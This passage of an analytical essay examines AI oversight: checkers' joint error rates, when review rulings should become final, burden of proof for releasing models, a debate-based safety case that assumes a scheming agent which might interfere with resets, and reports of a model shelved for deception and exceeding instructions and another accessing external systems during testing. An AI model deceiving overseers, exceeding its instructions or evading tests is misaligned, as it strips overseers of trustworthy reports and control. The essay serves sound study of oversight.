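The most useful figure would be the joint error rate, meaning how often all the checkers in a scheme accept the same wrong answer. Measuring it requires questions whose answers exist but are hidden from the checkers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but the human or AI checkers can't, and questions from finished research whose results came out after the AI models' training data ended.

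A convincing experiment would use an AI system trained to win the checkers' approval, because mistakes that survive such training are probably harder to catch than ordinary ones. Researchers would predict the joint error rate from the checkers' agreement, or from a small set of trusted answers in another field, and publish the prediction before looking at the hidden answers. If such predictions were close in several fields, including some without clear criteria, overseers could reasonably rely on them elsewhere. If the real rate were often several times higher than predicted, overseers would need trusted answers in each new field.

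Hossain and colleagues recommend using small sets of trusted answers to estimate judges' accuracy and find shared mistakes, but showing that joint errors are rare takes more data. If the checkers together catch all of 299 wrong answers, the overseer can be 95% confident that the joint error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 wrong answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers one starting point, with solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts marked the mistakes in many of them, so researchers can see whether a checker rejected a solution for the right reason. The medical set has 222 reliable examples and the main science set has 382, including correct solutions, so neither is large enough to show that joint errors are very rare.

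Even a successful experiment would be most informative about questions similar to those it used. An experiment that hides known answers can't include the question of whether a future model would turn on its developers if it had the chance, because nobody knows the answer yet. Any estimate of a checker's error rate on that question will depend partly on an assumption about how similar it is to questions people have been able to check.

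## When a final ruling should stand

Overseers who can't measure a checker's error rate still have to decide when its rulings become final. Another review costs money, takes time and may be wrong too. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that if another court sat above the US Supreme Court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts. The last reviewer's ruling stands because no one reviews it, so its finality doesn't show that the last reviewer makes fewer mistakes than earlier ones.

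### What another review is worth

Let e₀ be the chance that a ruling is wrong before a review and e₁ the chance afterward. If a wrong ruling costs S and the review costs C, including the cost of delay, the review is worth holding when

(e₀ − e₁) × S > C

Suppose S is 1,000 and C is 25. A review that cuts the chance of error from 10% to 6% saves 40 on average, which is more than C, so it is worth doing. A second review that cuts the chance from 6% to 5% saves only 10, which is less than C. The overseer should stop after the first review, even though the ruling still has a 6% chance of being wrong.

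A second review can achieve less than the first even if both reviewers are equally good. Suppose every reviewer reverses 71.5% of the wrong rulings they see, but also 3.5% of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent. The first review then lowers the chance that a ruling is wrong from 10% to 6%. Later reviews correct fewer errors and introduce more, because more of the rulings they see are already right.

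| Review | Chance of error afterward | Average saving if an error costs 1,000 | Average saving if an error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Second | 5% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Third | 4.75% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Fourth | 4.69% | 0.6 | 63 |
| Fifth | 4.67% | 0.2 | 16 |

If each review costs 25, making the stakes 100 times larger justifies only three more reviews. No number of reviews can bring the chance of error below about 4.7%. If the first ruling had only a 3% chance of being wrong, one such review would raise that chance to about 4.3%. Letting the first ruling stand can therefore be the right choice even when reviews are free. Courts similarly let an arbitrator's ordinary mistakes stand.

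The case against finality is strongest when nobody can undo the mistake. If a company wrongly clears a model that it runs on its own servers and notices a week later, it can switch the model off, limiting the harm to a week. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have a copy, and reversing the ruling won't recover them all. But a company that wrongly holds a model back can release it the following month. A single figure for S does not capture this difference between the two kinds of error.

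### Which side loses when doubt remains

Suppose a wrong release costs 99 times as much as a wrong delay. If the chance that a model is dangerous is p, releasing it costs 99p on average and delaying it costs 1 − p. Delay is the better choice when

99p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 1%. An unresolved doubt larger than that should block the release.

This rule will usually delay models that are safe. Take 100 models, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous. Delaying them all gives an expected loss of 98 (about 98 safe models at 1 each), while releasing them all gives an expected loss of 198 (about two dangerous models at 99 each). The overseer is right to delay them all, even though about 98 of the 100 developers could truthfully say that their model was safe.

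A 1% threshold is also hard for an evaluation to meet. If 10% of new models are dangerous and safe models always pass, the evaluation has to catch about 91% of the dangerous ones before the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls to 1%. In the earlier example of ten papers that all relied on one theory, the chance that the model was scheming never fell below 9%, so that model would stay blocked until somebody found a different kind of evidence.

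The default also determines who gains from prolonging a dispute. If a reviewer blocks a release while doubt remains, for example by rejecting any claim still unproven after the last round, a rival can hold up a safe model by raising one objection after another. If the release can go ahead despite doubt, the developer can contest the evaluation until launch day. The rival's abuse does much less damage than the developer's if wrongly releasing a model is 99 times as harmful as wrongly blocking one.

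People can reasonably dispute the ratio, though. At 9 to 1, the threshold rises to 10%. Delay also does more harm the longer it lasts. If each month of delay does 1 unit of harm, and a year of further study would settle the question, blocking a model for that year is worthwhile only if the doubt exceeds about 11%. A strict default is therefore easier to defend for a short block than for a long one.

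### Reopening a closed case

A ruling can be final and still allow narrow exceptions. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a US court reopen its own final judgment for a few reasons, including a mistake, new evidence or fraud by the other side. The party has to ask within a reasonable time, and within a year for those three reasons. New evidence counts only if the party couldn't have found it earlier with reasonable diligence, so nobody can hold evidence back for a second attempt. The rule also covers any other good reason, but in *BLOM Bank v. Honickman* (2025) the Supreme Court confirmed that this catch-all requires extraordinary circumstances. A party can't reopen a case just by arguing that the judge weighed the evidence badly.

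Most of these grounds have a natural equivalent for a decision to train or release an AI model.

| Ground for reopening a judgment | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| New evidence | An incident, or a new test that exposes behavior the old tests couldn't |
| Fraud or misconduct by the other side | The developer withheld results, or the model recognized the tests and behaved differently |
| The judgment is void | The evaluator tested a different version of the model |
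| An earlier judgment behind it has fallen | Researchers discredit the grader that produced the result |
| Continuing to enforce it is no longer fair | The developer has retrained the model or given it new tools |
| Other extraordinary circumstances | The evaluator had a hidden financial interest |

Two features of the rule don't carry over well to AI oversight. Its one-year limit makes sense when people have arranged their affairs around a judgment, but a model may be used more widely, and for riskier work, in its second year than in its first. A judgment also stays in force while the court considers reopening it. If a model might do irreversible harm, it is safer to suspend its use until someone rules.

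Developers who fail a review should be able to return with a changed model, but not to repeat the same test on the same model until it passes by luck.

Some AI rules already provide for reopening past conclusions. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should update a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI has a framework that maps its safety controls to this code, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

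A company can also reopen a decision about training. OpenAI did so after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company announced in August 2026 that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its safety rules. A developer in this position can return to an earlier saved version of the model. But if the model has already written code or training data for its successor, the developer has to review the successor too.

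### Why the safety case for debate stops at low stakes

When each error does little harm, an overseer can let wrong rulings stand and correct the system that made them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relied on this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers an AI agent that does AI research in a datacenter with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacenter.

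As UK AISI set it out, the developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a fraction ε of the time.
3. The error rate stays below ε in use, because debates continue to judge the agent's work and the developers keep retraining it on the results.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

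The sketch also formally defines low stakes. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. For example, if one decision can lose at most $1,000 and the developers retrain after every 500 decisions, the agent can lose at most $500,000 before they correct it. A billion-dollar project can absorb that loss. If one decision could destroy the whole project, even retraining after every decision would be too slow.

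The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. AISI can't tell which errors will slip past the human judges, so it assumes that each one does as much damage as possible, as if the agent were a skilled schemer. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad. On average, ten will be bad. If it takes 50 bad actions to sabotage a research paper without anyone noticing, sabotage is extremely unlikely. If one is enough, the chance of at least one bad action is more than 99.99%.

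However, a schemer wouldn't spread its errors evenly. An average of 0.1% over 100 runs would allow 1,000 bad actions in one run and none in the rest, so the limit has to hold within each run. Resetting the datacenter is meant to keep the runs separate. AISI concedes that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model.

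In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third is also false, because retraining corrects a model only after it has made a mistake. If a model behaved well throughout training and then caused a disaster on its first day of use, retraining would come too late to prevent it.

AISI expects that the most dangerous superhuman systems won't meet the low-stakes condition. It also doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis even where the stakes are low, partly because nobody knows how to show that a model isn't holding back its best arguments during training. It defends the work because some important uses may still qualify, including safety research by early advanced systems under careful conditions. Debate might also help at higher stakes if it screened an agent's proposed actions before the agent took any of them.

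### OpenAI's decisions about its own models

Releasing a frontier model is a single decision that can put a great deal at risk. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which makes those faults more serious.

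OpenAI made this decision alone. Under the version of its *Preparedness Framework* that predates the rewrite announced in August, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI can't release a model with highly dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the release. But if staff had disputed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the same leadership would have had the final say.

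The decision is still good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own tests even when doing so hurts its business. Courts treat a statement against the speaker's interest as more reliable than most hearsay, and a failed test that leads a company to cancel a launch deserves similar credit. A pass from the same tests deserves less, because the company profits from it. Shelving the model was also the safer choice, since OpenAI could have released it later if the tests proved wrong.

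On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of its process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This puts the burden of proof on the developer much earlier, while the model is still in training, but OpenAI both writes the safety case and judges it.

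Outsiders can now examine some of these arguments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organizations whose staff would work with internal material. Transluce's work directly examines the checker, since it agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test specific claims, such as that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.

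The terms on which an assessor works with OpenAI partly determine what happens when the two disagree. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

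These terms let readers see that a dispute exists, but they don't decide who is right, and OpenAI still decides whether to release. Readers could treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to doubt more, as a court may do when a party withholds evidence. If doubts above 1% should block a release, this added doubt could matter a great deal.

Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz,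 who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the program fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Apollo Research itself had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would take the final decision away from the developer but make it hard to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the version Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack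 or a model that escaped its developer's control.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to make the case for a block, so doubt would favor release. How much it did so would depend on how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a "risk." If Commerce had to show that one was more likely than not, a model with a 20% chance of causing one could be released. If a catastrophe is 99 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe model, the expected harm would be 19.8 from releasing that model and 0.8 from delaying it. If a 1% chance were enough, Commerce would only have to convince the judge that the chance was at least that high. Even then, a model that seemed likely to cause a disaster in two years but not in two weeks could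 be released because the risk might not count as "imminent."

Independent evaluators who register with Commerce would supply much of the evidence. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, although that condition alone wouldn't stop a lab from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, so a lab might gain time by disputing a draft before the assessment was finished. In court, the judge would have to decide how far to trust the evaluation.

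In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrides some state laws after other safety advocates objected.

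The company described its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. There is also a serious argument for involving a court. An official who could block any model on suspicion could use that power to punish a company for its politics, and a court would give the company a hearing before a judge with no stake in the result. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, thought a court-enforceable test was far more useful than voluntary principles, but questioned whether a company should write the first draft of a test for its own liability.

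### Amodei's November proposals

The following month, Anthropic's CEO went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

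Under this outline, the developer has to produce evidence before anyone accuses it of anything, and the government can act before a model is finished. Lawyers distinguish this duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law based on the outline would have to specify who bears the burden of persuasion and whether training stops while a developer and an outside tester argue about a result. If training continues, a three-month dispute could outlast the training run it concerns.

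The waiting period avoids part of this problem because it applies regardless of the test results. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, and a lab can't shorten the wait by attacking an evaluator. But the parties could still argue about whether a model is "much stronger" than the last one. When the wait ends, any remaining doubt again favors the side without the burden of proof.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that delay would postpone large benefits in medicine and science. Anyone who accepts this will consider a wrong delay more harmful, and so tolerate more doubt before blocking a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay in the series, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf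 pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI has since proposed that every developer be required to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. That would put the burden of persuasion on the developer. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.
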